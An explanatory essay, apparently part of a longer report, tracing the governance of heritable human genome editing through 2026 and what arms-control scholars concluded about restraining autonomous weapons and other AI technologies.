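Neither side wanted anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in 2019, but they disagreed about what the default should be once editing worked. Under the moratorium, heritable editing would stay prohibited until a government had consulted its people and decided to allow it. Under a pathway, a team that met the standards could expect approval, so whoever wrote the standards would have much of the power to decide whether editing went ahead.

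In June 2019, within three months of the halt, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to start pregnancies with edited embryos. He later proposed correcting a deafness gene in the embryos of couples who were both deaf because of it. All of such a couple's children would inherit the condition, so the couple could not avoid it by choosing among their embryos. Rebrikov said he would ask for official permission. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and he has never announced a pregnancy. He had the skill, the desire and some possible patients, so the regulator's refusal probably made a difference.

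### The commission, the WHO and the London summit

The American academies and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission, which published *Heritable Human Genome Editing* in September 2020. Its members concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy until scientists could change embryos precisely and reliably without unwanted changes, and that they could not yet do so. They then set out, in more detail than anyone had before, which uses a country might consider first:

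- The disease must be serious and caused by a single gene.
- The edit must turn the faulty gene into a version that is common in the population and known to be harmless.
- No embryo without the disease may undergo editing.
- The parents must have no other way, or only a very poor chance, of having a healthy child related to both of them.

He Jiankui's experiment would have met none of these conditions. The third is especially strict because editing works best in a newly fertilised egg, which a clinic can't test for the disease without destroying it. If one egg in four has the disease, editing all of them exposes three healthy embryos to risk in order to treat one. The condition therefore limits the first trials mostly to couples whose embryos would all have the disease.

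The World Health Organization (WHO) formed its own committee after the news about He. In July 2019 the WHO's director-general, responding to the committee's interim advice, said that regulators everywhere should not allow further clinical work on the human germline until people had properly considered the implications. In its final recommendations, in July 2021, the committee mostly proposed ways to improve oversight: a public registry of trials, a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe research, and help for countries with weak regulators. A reporting channel would have been useful in 2018, when Matthew Porteus did not know whom to tell about He. But the WHO can only advise, and clinics that intend to break the law are unlikely to register their trials.

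A third summit met in London in March 2023. Its organisers declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", because scientists had not met the necessary safety standards and countries lacked rules for governing it. They also said public debate was important for deciding whether the technology should be used at all. The 2018 committee in Hong Kong had called for a pathway to trials, but their 2023 statement did not include such a call. The scientific establishment had therefore moved back towards the supporters of a moratorium, though without using the word "moratorium".

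### What national laws forbid

The best survey of the law is still *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), by Baylis, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn. They looked for policies in 106 countries and found relevant ones in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, 70 of them without exceptions. The five that allowed exceptions were Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates. No country explicitly permitted heritable editing. Germline editing in laboratory research was prohibited in 23 countries and explicitly permitted in 11.

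Baylis had signed the call for a moratorium, and two of the other authors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. Their count is still usable because they published the policies they counted, but it includes guidelines as well as statutes. A university scientist who ignores a guideline may lose a grant, while a private clinic may face no penalty.

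Since March 2021, implanting an edited human embryo has been a crime in China, under the same amendment that covers cloned embryos. This closed the legal gap that He's trial had left for licensed doctors. In 2024 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines that rule out clinical research on heritable editing.

A section of South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines set conditions for heritable editing research, and critics, including Baylis, read this as permission. The country's health research ethics council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). The council has stated that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act authorised heritable editing as therapy. The Act prohibits reproductive cloning, and lawyers dispute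 whether this prohibition also covers heritable editing.

A national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 discussed the question without deciding it. The law professor Donrich Thaldar argued there that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should cover heritable editing. He drew on a recent court ruling about choosing a child's sex in IVF. If judges accepted his argument, the state would have to justify restricting the practice. According to Wits University, there is still no country with a law explicitly permitting it, as the survey found six years earlier.

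### Britain's exception for mitochondria

Britain permits one heritable change. In 2015 Parliament approved regulations that let licensed clinics replace faulty mitochondria. The Newcastle clinic fertilises both the patient's egg and a donor's egg. It then removes the chromosomes from the donor's egg and replaces them with those from the patient's fertilised egg.

Hyslop and colleagues (2025) reported the first results from Newcastle in *Mitochondrial Donation and Preimplantation Genetic Testing for mtDNA Disease*. Of 22 women who had the treatment, seven had given birth to eight children, four of them girls, and another was pregnant. In six of the newborns, the level of faulty mitochondrial DNA was at least 95% lower than in the mother's fertilised egg. In the other two it was 77 to 88% lower, because some of the mother's mitochondria had travelled with her chromosomes. Doctors don't expect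 levels this low to cause disease, but the children are very young and the level can change as they grow.

Girls born through mitochondrial donation may pass the donor's mitochondria on to their own children, but the British government avoided calling the treatment genetic modification by reserving that term for changes to the chromosomes. Although convenient, this distinction had some basis, since the treatment does not rewrite any genes and the donor's mitochondrial DNA has already worked in a healthy woman.

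The births have not so far been a first step towards heritable editing, though people who oppose it on principle could see them as one. Parliament wrote a narrow exception after years of public consultation and expert review, and the regulator approves each patient separately. Eleven years after that exception, British law still forbids clinics to use an embryo with edited chromosomes.

### The call for ten years

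On 27 May 2025 three societies representing the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they considered the technique unsafe, saw no compelling medical need for it, and believed the world lacked the regulations and ethical agreement to proceed. Bruce Levine, a past president of one of the societies, said the tools to make it safe would not be available for at least ten years.

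The societies wanted stronger legal prohibitions on clinical use. They also wanted to deny money and academic rewards to researchers who went ahead without approval, and to restrict those researchers' access to equipment and materials. Their call did not cover somatic editing, and in the announcement they did not ask laboratories to stop editing embryos that would not be transferred to a womb.

More than 400 organisations belong to the Alliance, many of them companies that sell or develop somatic therapies. A scandal over edited babies could frighten their investors, patients and regulators. The American committee that refused germline proposals in 1985 had a similar reason to protect somatic work. That doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but the societies' members had little to lose by waiting, because few of them were selling heritable editing.

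They repeated the call that November, after news reports about companies with plans to edit embryos. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* adds a demand for safety data from several generations of monkeys before anyone advances human germline editing. Rhesus monkeys take about four years to mature, so two generations would take up most of the ten years. The moratorium would now last until governance, medical justification and multigenerational safety were all in place, instead of ending on a set date, and it could easily outlast 2035.

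### The companies

Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (June 2025) identified one of the first of these companies, Bootstrap Bio. The Californian firm was about 18 months old and seeking funding. It intended to prevent inherited disease and enhance desirable traits, and was reportedly interested in intelligence.

Two months later the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she had named her company Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, because she thought ending genetic disease was a mission on the same scale. She promised to work openly. The firm was soon renamed Manhattan Genomics. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*, it recruited a well-known IVF doctor, two reproductive biologists from a large primate research centre and a pioneer of three-person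 embryos as "scientific contributors".

Manhattan Genomics closed within a year. *Q&A* (Cross, 2026), an interview for Endpoints News, describes Tie, then 29, as a college dropout who had started genetic screening and telemedicine companies. She had also announced an apparent marriage to He Jiankui, and then their separation. In March 2026 she launched a successor in New York, Origin Genomics, with stricter limits. It would correct genes for severe inherited diseases, operate only in the United States and submit its research to an independent ethics board.

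Origin cannot legally run a trial in an American clinic because Congress bars the FDA from accepting an application for one. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal rules and also wants to offer mitochondrial replacement. States passed those laws mainly so that very sick patients could take drugs the FDA had not approved, so embryos are an odd fit for them, and a state cannot cancel a federal restriction. As of September 2026, the company was still testing its methods on cells, judging by a photograph caption in Stein (2026), *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*.

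The best-funded company is Preventive, in San Francisco. By October 2025, its founder, the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, had secured $30 million, which *MIT Technology Review* called the largest known investment in the field. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (Sharma, *This startup wants to edit embryos*). Harrington says the company is researching whether editing can be made safe, with the aim of preventing disease. He has estimated that editing an embryo would cost only about $5,000, according to an article reposted by cybertechmag (2025). The same article reported that none of the three American start-ups had significant staff or facilities.

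*The Wall Street Journal* then investigated the Bay Area start-ups, as a KQED radio discussion recounts, and reported that Preventive had been looking for places where it could work legally. These included the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries with an exception in the 2020 survey. Many IVF patients could afford a $5,000 procedure in a permissive country, but that estimate leaves out the years of research and animal testing that would have to come first.

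Thirty million dollars is a modest sum in biotechnology, and one of the three companies closed before announcing any funding. Even so, these firms mark a change from He Jiankui's work, whose backers mostly stayed out of public view. Preventive's backers are among the best-known people in the technology industry and have let their names be used.

### Base editing in two laboratories

On 1 June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University posted a preprint that made the companies' plans look less remote. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary CRISPR with base editing. A base editor also uses a guide and the Cas9 protein, but its Cas9 is modified to nick one strand of the DNA instead of cutting both. In the version used here, an enzyme attached to the Cas9 chemically alters the letter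 A so that the cell reads it as G.

That difference matters because early human embryos are bad at repairing a complete break in DNA. In 2020 Egli's team used ordinary CRISPR on a gene for blindness, and about half the embryos failed to repair the break. Some lost the whole chromosome. Egli told Zimmer (2026), in *The New York Times*, that the consequences were "absolutely catastrophic".

The team used the new editor to make two edits. One disables PCSK9, a gene whose naturally occurring faults lower cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. The other switches on HBG1 and HBG2, genes for a fetal form of haemoglobin that can ease sickle-cell disease. The team chose these targets because its donated embryos were healthy and others had already tested the guide RNAs. It injected the editor into newly fertilised eggs, or into eggs together with the sperm, and later took the embryos apart and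 sequenced the DNA of individual cells.

The preprint's comparison strongly favoured the base editor:

| | Ordinary CRISPR | Base editor |
|---|---|---|
| Large deletions found at the targets | 2 in 48 tests | 0 in 151 tests |
| Tests that gave no result | 17 of 48 | 0 of 151 |
| Chromosome breaks at the targets | 25, in 23 cells | 0, in 117 cells |

The failed tests count against ordinary CRISPR too, since large deletions can cause them.

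The editor also made the intended change in most cells. Of 77 cells from embryos that received it as a ready-made protein, 61% had the PCSK9 edit in both copies of the gene, 23% in one copy and 16% in neither. When the team instead injected messenger RNA, so that the embryos would make the editor, none of 19 embryos got past the first few divisions. Of 25 embryos that received the protein after fertilisation, 8 reached the later stages. The team derived three lines of apparently normal stem cells from edited embryos.

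Two kinds of error remained. Seven of nine embryos were mosaics, with different versions of PCSK9 in different cells. This is partly because a fertilised egg has usually duplicated its chromosomes by the time of the injection, so it holds four copies of each gene. Across the 77 cells, the editor had changed about 73% of the copies. If each copy had that chance independently, all four would change in about 28% of eggs (0.73⁴). Jerabek and colleagues think the remedy is to edit before the chromosomes duplicate, roughly 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation, but they had too little data to tell whether this works.

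The other error was editing in the wrong place, and its frequency depended heavily on the guide. With the haemoglobin guide, the editor changed 11 of the 14 suspect sites the team examined. At one of those sites, it changed about 37% of the DNA the team read, compared with 52% at the intended target. With the PCSK9 guide, the team checked 146 sites and found editing at one, at a rate below 1%.

The version of the study that *Nature* published on 9 September had less favourable results. Large deletions did occur after base editing, though much less often than with CRISPR, according to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*. The editor had also made unpredictable changes near the target and elsewhere. In some experiments every cell had the intended edit, but Egli said it was "currently not possible" to use the method safely for patients. The earlier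 finding of no deletions in 151 tests was compatible with a true rate of around 2%, even if every test was independent, and many of the tests came from the same embryos, so it was far weaker evidence than a clinic would need.

IOCB Prague, a Czech institute, paid for much of the project. Its *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) quotes the lead author, Štěpán Jeřábek, saying the goal was to understand DNA repair rather than to modify people.

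Kathy Niakan's laboratory in Cambridge published base-editing research in June with an equally academic purpose. In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, Bower, Orsi and colleagues (2026) disabled a gene called NANOG to see what it does. Without it, embryos did not properly form the cells that would become the body, so they could not have developed into children. Of 28 embryos, 12 began to form blastocysts, which is close to the normal rate. Clinics usually transfer embryos at the blastocyst stage.

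The editing was again good but uneven. The team found the intended change in 39 of 46 samples from those 12 embryos. In 17 samples both copies of the gene had changed, and the other 22 had one changed copy or a mixture of cells. The guide caused at most 0.15% editing at ten other likely sites, and the team saw no lost pieces of chromosome. David Liu, who had signed the 2019 call for a moratorium, co-wrote the paper. His participation was consistent with the moratorium, which would have allowed this kind of research, but other people can also learn from these experiments how to edit an embryo.

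Researchers in China had tried base editing on human embryos before either team did. *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports their work on embryos that could not develop normally. The 2026 experiments added normally fertilised embryos, a direct comparison with CRISPR and much closer inspection of the damage.

### Critics and supporters

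Much of the reaction came in June, before the less favourable version appeared. The chemist Alexis Komor said in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* that "the cat's out of the bag." Fyodor Urnov, who had called in 2015 for a halt even to laboratory editing of embryos, told Zimmer that Egli's team was giving "baby improvers" a how-to manual. He saw no reason to prefer an untested technique to ordinary IVF with embryo screening. The bioethicist Ana Iltis warned that some harms might not appear until after birth.

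Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon, found the method promising but wanted to see the final results. Brown (2026), in *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*, a newsletter from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, welcomed a process that could let scientists repair disease-causing DNA. The experiment, however, disabled a working gene in healthy embryos, with a change that is not known to occur in nature. Jerabek and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their edits would meet the 2020 commission's conditions.

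The federal government does not fund research on human embryos, so the next stage of Egli's research has a commercial sponsor, Nucleus Genomics. The company screens IVF embryos for disease and for traits such as height and intelligence, and in 2025 it advertised on the New York subway with the slogan "have your best baby". Its chief clinical officer, Nathan Treff, is an author of the preprint. A spokeswoman told Zimmer that the firm saw itself as a natural route for bringing such technologies into clinics. In this case the ban on federal money has shifted the research to a company with a commercial interest in it, although many people regard the ban as a brake.

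The argument continued through the autumn. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, restated the case for at least ten years without heritable editing. Hunt heads the Alliance that issued the 2025 call. Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for international rules with credible oversight in the medical journal *JAMA*, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). By contrast, the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that new ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Reversibility would help answer the objection that descendants never consented, but it would help the first child less, because that child would have lived with any mistake since before birth.

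### What still holds the halt in place

The technical dangers of editing embryos are a weaker barrier than they were in 2019. He Jiankui's method could destroy a chromosome, which base editing mostly avoids. Mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells differ genetically, is a harder problem, particularly because the few cells a clinic can test will form the placenta rather than the child. An editor that worked before the chromosomes duplicated might solve this within a few years. Levine's confidence that the tools would be missing for ten years already looks hard to justify, though Egli's published results support his view for now.

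Investors have also appeared, though the sums are small. Professional opinion is more mixed. Official bodies have, if anything, hardened their position, moving from talk of a pathway in 2018 to calls for a ten-year halt in 2025, and Egli himself opposes clinical use for now. But the penalty for being associated with the idea has weakened. The gene therapy societies asked everyone to deny recognition to people who pursue heritable editing outside established rules, yet established reproductive scientists lent their names to Manhattan Genomics.

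The law has held up best. China has made its prohibition stricter, South Africa withdrew its guideline, Congress has kept renewing its budget clause, and none of the companies has announced a pregnancy. The weak point is that many countries have no clear prohibition, and a company needs only one such country with a competent IVF clinic.

Embryo screening also removes most of the medical need for editing. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a three in four chance of not having the disease. The chance that every embryo is affected is about 1 in 1,000 with five embryos and 1 in 16 with two. Treff and others therefore think editing could help couples with few embryos, who might otherwise have to discard them all, though even these couples can usually try another round of IVF. Screening fails completely only for rare couples, such as two people with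 cystic fibrosis or the deaf couples Rebrikov wanted to treat.

Screening is a poor substitute, however, for what some of the companies hope to sell, because it only lets a couple choose among the embryos they already have. It cannot give a child a protective gene that neither parent carries. Michèle Ramsay and Janine Scholefield, who led the scientific discussion in Pretoria, pointed out that common diseases and traits such as intelligence involve many genes, and that nobody knows which combination to change. Egli guesses that an embryo might tolerate edits to three, four or perhaps five genes. That would be far too few to redesign a person, but editing PCSK9 to lower the risk of heart disease involves only one gene.

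## What scholars of arms control and technology drew from the cases for AI

People argued about whether humanity can give up a technology long before anyone edited a baby's genes. In 2000 Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay about the dangers he expected from new technologies, including intelligent machines. He doubted that any shield could protect people from them and concluded, in a line Matthijs Maas quotes in Verfassungsblog, that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment". By this he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. His precedents were arms control agreements, in particular those on nuclear and biological weapons.

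The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected the opposite in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". If this prediction is right, the policy Joy recommended looks hopeless, but Bostrom didn't go that far. He pointed out that development efforts might cease, and that it matters when people obtain a capability and who gets it first, which means even a temporary delay can be worthwhile.

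Refuting the conjecture would require an important capability that people could obtain but never do, even as technology in general keeps advancing. The conjecture sets no deadline, so a long absence can weaken it but not refute it. Weavers, for example, worked for five thousand years before they had the flying shuttle.

The conjecture also concerns what people are able to do, not what they choose to do. Blinding lasers and heritable genome editing are therefore no evidence against it, because Norinco and the US Army already had working laser weapons in 1995 and He Jiankui carried out heritable editing in 2018. Human cloning is the only case that might count against it, since nobody has confirmed a cloned child, although the monkeys cloned in 2018 suggest that one is feasible. But the eight years since then are a short time, and a defender of the conjecture could always reply that a cloned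 child isn't an "important" capability. Because "important" can be interpreted so loosely, the conjecture is hard to test against any of the three cases.

### The laser ban as a model for autonomous weapons

Campaigners first applied the laser precedent to AI in a dispute over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human deciding on each one. The members of the CCW, the convention that contains the laser protocol, took up the subject in 2013. Two years later, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic sent them a memorandum, *Precedent for Preemption*, which proposed a preemptive ban modelled on Protocol IV.

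Much of the memorandum draws moral and legal parallels between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Delegates in 1995 called blinding lasers abhorrent to the conscience of humanity, and many people feel the same way about a machine that decides whom to kill. Sweden thought blinding lasers were already illegal but wanted a specific rule because others had doubts, and the legality of autonomous weapons was also uncertain. The laser ban did not stop armies from using lasers for other purposes, so a ban on autonomous weapons need not affect self-driving cars or remote-controlled drones. It would restrict research only if the results could serve no other purpose or if the researchers explicitly intended them for such weapons. This would still go further than Protocol IV, which does not restrict research.

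The parallel between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons most likely to persuade a defence ministry was the danger that they would spread. The Red Cross had estimated that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts thought rich countries could keep the weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this prospect helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did. In an open letter in July 2015, more than 3,000 AI and robotics experts made a similar prediction about autonomous weapons, writing that they would need no costly or rare materials and could become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

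Crootof replied on 24 November 2015 that the laser ban was a poor precedent, partly because a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not be preemptive. Human Rights Watch had written that such weapons did not exist yet. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015), a longer article, defined them as weapons capable of "independently selecting and engaging targets" based on information they gather and constraints that people have programmed. Armies already had weapons that fit this definition. Crootof listed British and Israeli missiles that find their own targets after launch, Chinese and Russian sea mines that determine when to release a torpedo, and robots that reportedly guarded borders and bases in Israel, Russia and South Korea.

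### Twelve factors

Crootof examined nine weapons or methods of war that states or churches had tried to ban, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and found eight traits that seemed to make a ban more likely to succeed. In a similar study, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015), another law professor, identified six traits and thought effectiveness might matter most. He drew attention to weapons that can reach previously unreachable enemies. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons cause terrible suffering, but few other weapons are as good at reaching soldiers in bunkers and trenches, and armies are still allowed to use them against soldiers.

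Crootof merged the two lists into twelve factors in her reply to Human Rights Watch. The table groups them and applies them to both weapons. She did not discuss every factor for lasers, so some of the laser entries come from the history of the ban.

| A ban is more likely to succeed if... | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| **Military value** | | |
| the weapon is ineffective | Somewhat useful | Uniquely effective where people would be too slow or could not survive |
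| armies have another way to do the job | Often, with dazzlers | Often not |
| its uses and effects are familiar | Yes | No, armies are still discovering uses |
| it is unlikely to disrupt armies or society | Yes | No |
| armed forces don't already rely on it | Yes | No, several use it |
| **Harm** | | |
| it causes needless injury | Yes | Not inherently, since a robot's bullet wounds like a soldier's |
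| nobody can aim it at soldiers alone | No | Not inherently |
| **Law and politics** | | |
| states have regulated something similar | Not directly | Not directly |
| the public is alarmed and campaigners are active | Yes | Yes |
| enough of the important states are committed | Yes, after the American reversal | No |
| the ban is clear and narrow | Yes | No agreed definition |
| others can spot violations | With difficulty | With great difficulty |

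Only the campaign favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The other eleven factors were irrelevant, inconclusive or against it.

Blinding lasers fail at least three of the tests, so a ban can succeed without passing all of them. Some tests also predict success better than others. Crootof notes that campaigners have claimed needless injury in nearly every modern attempt to ban a weapon, including the failures. A weapon's effectiveness is a better guide, since most failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and could, at the time, do something no other weapon could. Chemical weapons are one exception, because they have proved useful in many battles and the ban on them is among the more successful.

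Her most damaging point is about how a treaty would define the weapons it bans. If it covers only machines far more independent than today's, states may sign because they would give up nothing. If it covers the missiles and sentry guns they already own, they will refuse. She also cites Nicolas Marsh's point that limiting a ban to very advanced machines would weaken one argument for it. Campaigners object that robots can't make the moral judgements that soldiers make, but a robot that reasoned as well as a person presumably could. The laser negotiators had an easier task because they could permit nearly every laser an army wanted and forbid only the ones built to blind.

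### A greater danger and a higher price

Human Rights Watch admitted that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas autonomous weapons could revolutionise it, and concluded that this made an early ban more urgent. Once such weapons are in service, armies will be much less willing to give them up. Crootof complained that the group's memorandum left out how this difference would affect states' willingness to give up the weapons.

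Both points are sound. The more a weapon could change war, the more there is to gain by stopping it early, but also the more a government thinks it would lose by going without. The argument that weapons spread is the best answer to this difficulty because it appeals to armies' own interests. An advantage that rivals can copy within a few years is less valuable than it looks. But a general would have to believe that rivals would also abstain, and the factors at the bottom of the table give him little reason to believe that.

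Crootof thought states might regulate what they would not prohibit, and she agreed with Human Rights Watch that the CCW should set up a group of experts. The CCW did so, and the group was still talking in November 2026, when the CCW's members met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots that 130 countries favoured binding rules. About a dozen opposed them, including Israel, Russia and the United States. In 2014 only five states had called for a ban. Binding rules are a looser demand than a ban, but opinion had clearly moved.

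Before the conference opened, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Under the consensus rule, either country could block them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting through the last night from the perspective of those who wanted a treaty. The majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "instrument", which might or might not be binding. At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the delegates had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

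The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft a text on autonomous weapons, and states will then decide whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). During the conference, the United States argued for voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law was enough. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a significant step forward, but the Red Cross regretted it.

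The record so far supports Crootof's doubts about a ban, but not her hope that regulation would be easier. In 1995 the United States dropped its opposition to a laser protocol within months, after the Pentagon had found little use for the weapons. The Pentagon is unlikely to reach the same conclusion about autonomous weapons.

### Weighing usefulness against horror

Scharre and Lamberth grouped these factors into a simpler scheme in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that a limit on a weapon works best when it is both desirable and feasible.

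A state wants to limit a weapon when the weapon's horror outweighs its military value. Horror here includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the power to upset the political order. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but they are also decisive, so the states that have them keep them. Gas is useful too, because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Most states have still given it up, because that advantage is small compared with the suffering gas causes and because an enemy would respond in kind. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. Syria's government did use gas, against people who could not retaliate with it.

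Four conditions make a limit feasible:

- **Clarity.** States must know exactly what they may not do. "No gas" is easy to understand and remember.
- **Compliance.** They must be able to keep the rule in practice. Between the world wars, states tried to restrict how submarines attacked merchant ships. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost the concealment that protected it, and the limits collapsed in wartime.
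- **Verification.** Each state needs some way to tell whether the others are complying, although satellites or spies may do as well as formal inspections.
- **Numbers.** The fewer states that have to agree, the better. The United States and the Soviet Union could manage very complicated missile treaties because there were only two of them.

The ban on blinding laser weapons is desirable, clear and easy to obey. Its verification is weak, but that has mattered little because armies could easily do without the weapons.

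AI is harder to restrict than these technologies in almost every respect. Scharre and Lamberth compare it with electricity, and think a pledge of "no AI" in war would be like a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late 19th century. It would have been unclear whether such a pledge covered railways that carried soldiers. But states of that period did ban particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, and Scharre and Lamberth expect that states could also ban particular military uses of AI.

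Some scholars recommend that an early ban address the purpose of a weapon rather than its technical details, because details change. In 1899 delegates banned shells that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters, which the ban did not cover. Protocol IV avoids this problem because it depends on what a laser is designed to do.

The hardest problem is checking whether states comply. A guided bomb with clever software may look exactly like one without it. Inspectors might examine the code, but its owner could replace it after they left, much faster than anyone could build a new missile. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a treaty might instead restrict something visible. For example, if states fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones. Outsiders can see a drone's size and weapon, so this ban would be much easier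 to check than a rule that a person must steer each drone, which would be nearly impossible to verify.

The second treaty is far more demanding, because an army would have to give up the piloted drones it finds useful as well as the autonomous ones it might have agreed to do without. In this case, whatever makes the rule more feasible also makes it less desirable. Cold War negotiators accepted a similar bargain when they banned whole classes of missile instead of just the nuclear-armed ones, but they had only two parties to satisfy.

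Another visible target for controls is the computer chips that AI systems run on. In 2020 the United States was able to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan because the factories there depended on American equipment. As long as so few firms can make the best chips, only a few governments need to agree on controlling them. Scharre and Lamberth warn that such controls also encourage the countries they are used against to build their own factories.

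### Whether a failed rule is wasted

Watts and Crootof judged bans mostly by whether they restrained armies. Some scholars of international relations consider this standard too short-term. They argue that an early rule can be valuable even when it seems to fail, because later negotiators can build on it. They base this on attempts to regulate explosive bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers before armies had used these weapons much.

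Explosive bullets are their best case. A narrow, self-serving rule against them grew into a broader one in under forty years. In 1868 Russia called a conference in St Petersburg to ban a new bullet that exploded inside the body. Nineteen states signed the declaration, but it applied only to wars between them, which left Britain free to use the bullets in its colonies. In the 1890s British officials began making the dum-dum, a bullet that expanded instead of exploding and caused much the same wounds. The government insisted that this was legal, but critics said it violated the spirit of the declaration, and in 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned expanding bullets too. Britain held out until 1907, then accepted the ban, largely to protect its reputation.

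Bombing is a much harder case for the argument. The 1899 conference banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, because delegates expected balloons to become more accurate soon. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in flying and opposed a general renewal. An Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in 1911. Lawyers drafted rules on air warfare in 1923, but no government adopted them, and air forces burned cities in the Second World War. States did not agree on formal rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977. Those who defend early law point out that the League of Nations invoked the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s, and that a Japanese court treated them as customary law in 1963.

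That is true, but it took 78 years, and the people the rules were meant to protect died in enormous numbers during that time. Counting failures as foundations also makes the theory hard to disprove, because a later success is always possible. The popes' bans on the crossbow, in 1097 and 1139, may be an example of a rule that produced no later success. For autonomous weapons, where each bad outcome would be terrible but limited, the idea that today's drafts may be useful in 2050 offers some comfort. It offers much less to anyone who fears a disaster from which humanity could not recover, since nobody would be left to improve the law.

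States sometimes support limits on a promising weapon, since a country that expects to lose a race has good reason to call it off. Britain refused to join the ban on bombing from balloons in 1899 but supported renewing it in 1907, because it had come to fear that aircraft would threaten its navy. Similarly, Britain's rivals were glad to outlaw a bullet that was mainly British.

### The technologies that nobody counts

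Maas looked beyond weapons treaties. In Verfassungsblog he argues that people underestimate how often states and firms have held back, because they remember technologies that were built, such as the atomic bomb, better than those that were abandoned. Few people know that the physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or that the United States gave up a scheme to ring the earth with half a billion copper needles so that its military radio would always work. Other proposals were presumably rejected in committee and left no public record.

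Maas also gives an example from AI. Early research on neural networks, the approach behind today's leading systems, may have been delayed by decades because money and hardware went to a rival approach. Nobody had decided that neural networks were dangerous, so the delay wasn't deliberate restraint. But it suggests that investment in hardware can steer a field, and Maas lists such investment among the ways of influencing technology that lawyers might study.

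A long list of abandoned projects needs checking case by case. Maas's list includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but according to Scharre and Lamberth, Japan never outlawed guns. From 1607 its rulers gathered the gunsmiths in one city, paid them whether or not they made anything, and ordered very few guns. The policy is still an impressive example of a government giving up a weapon that worked, and it lasted while Japan was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. When American warships arrived in 1853 with 64-pounder cannon, the guns defending the coast fired shot of six to eight pounds. Japan then rearmed as fast as it could.

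Maas finds that projects were easier to abandon when they needed a long and uncertain effort with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He considered all three conditions weaker or absent for AI in 2022, and he doesn't claim that his cases make restraint on AI likely. AI companies now sell each improvement as they make it, so the first condition is plainly absent.

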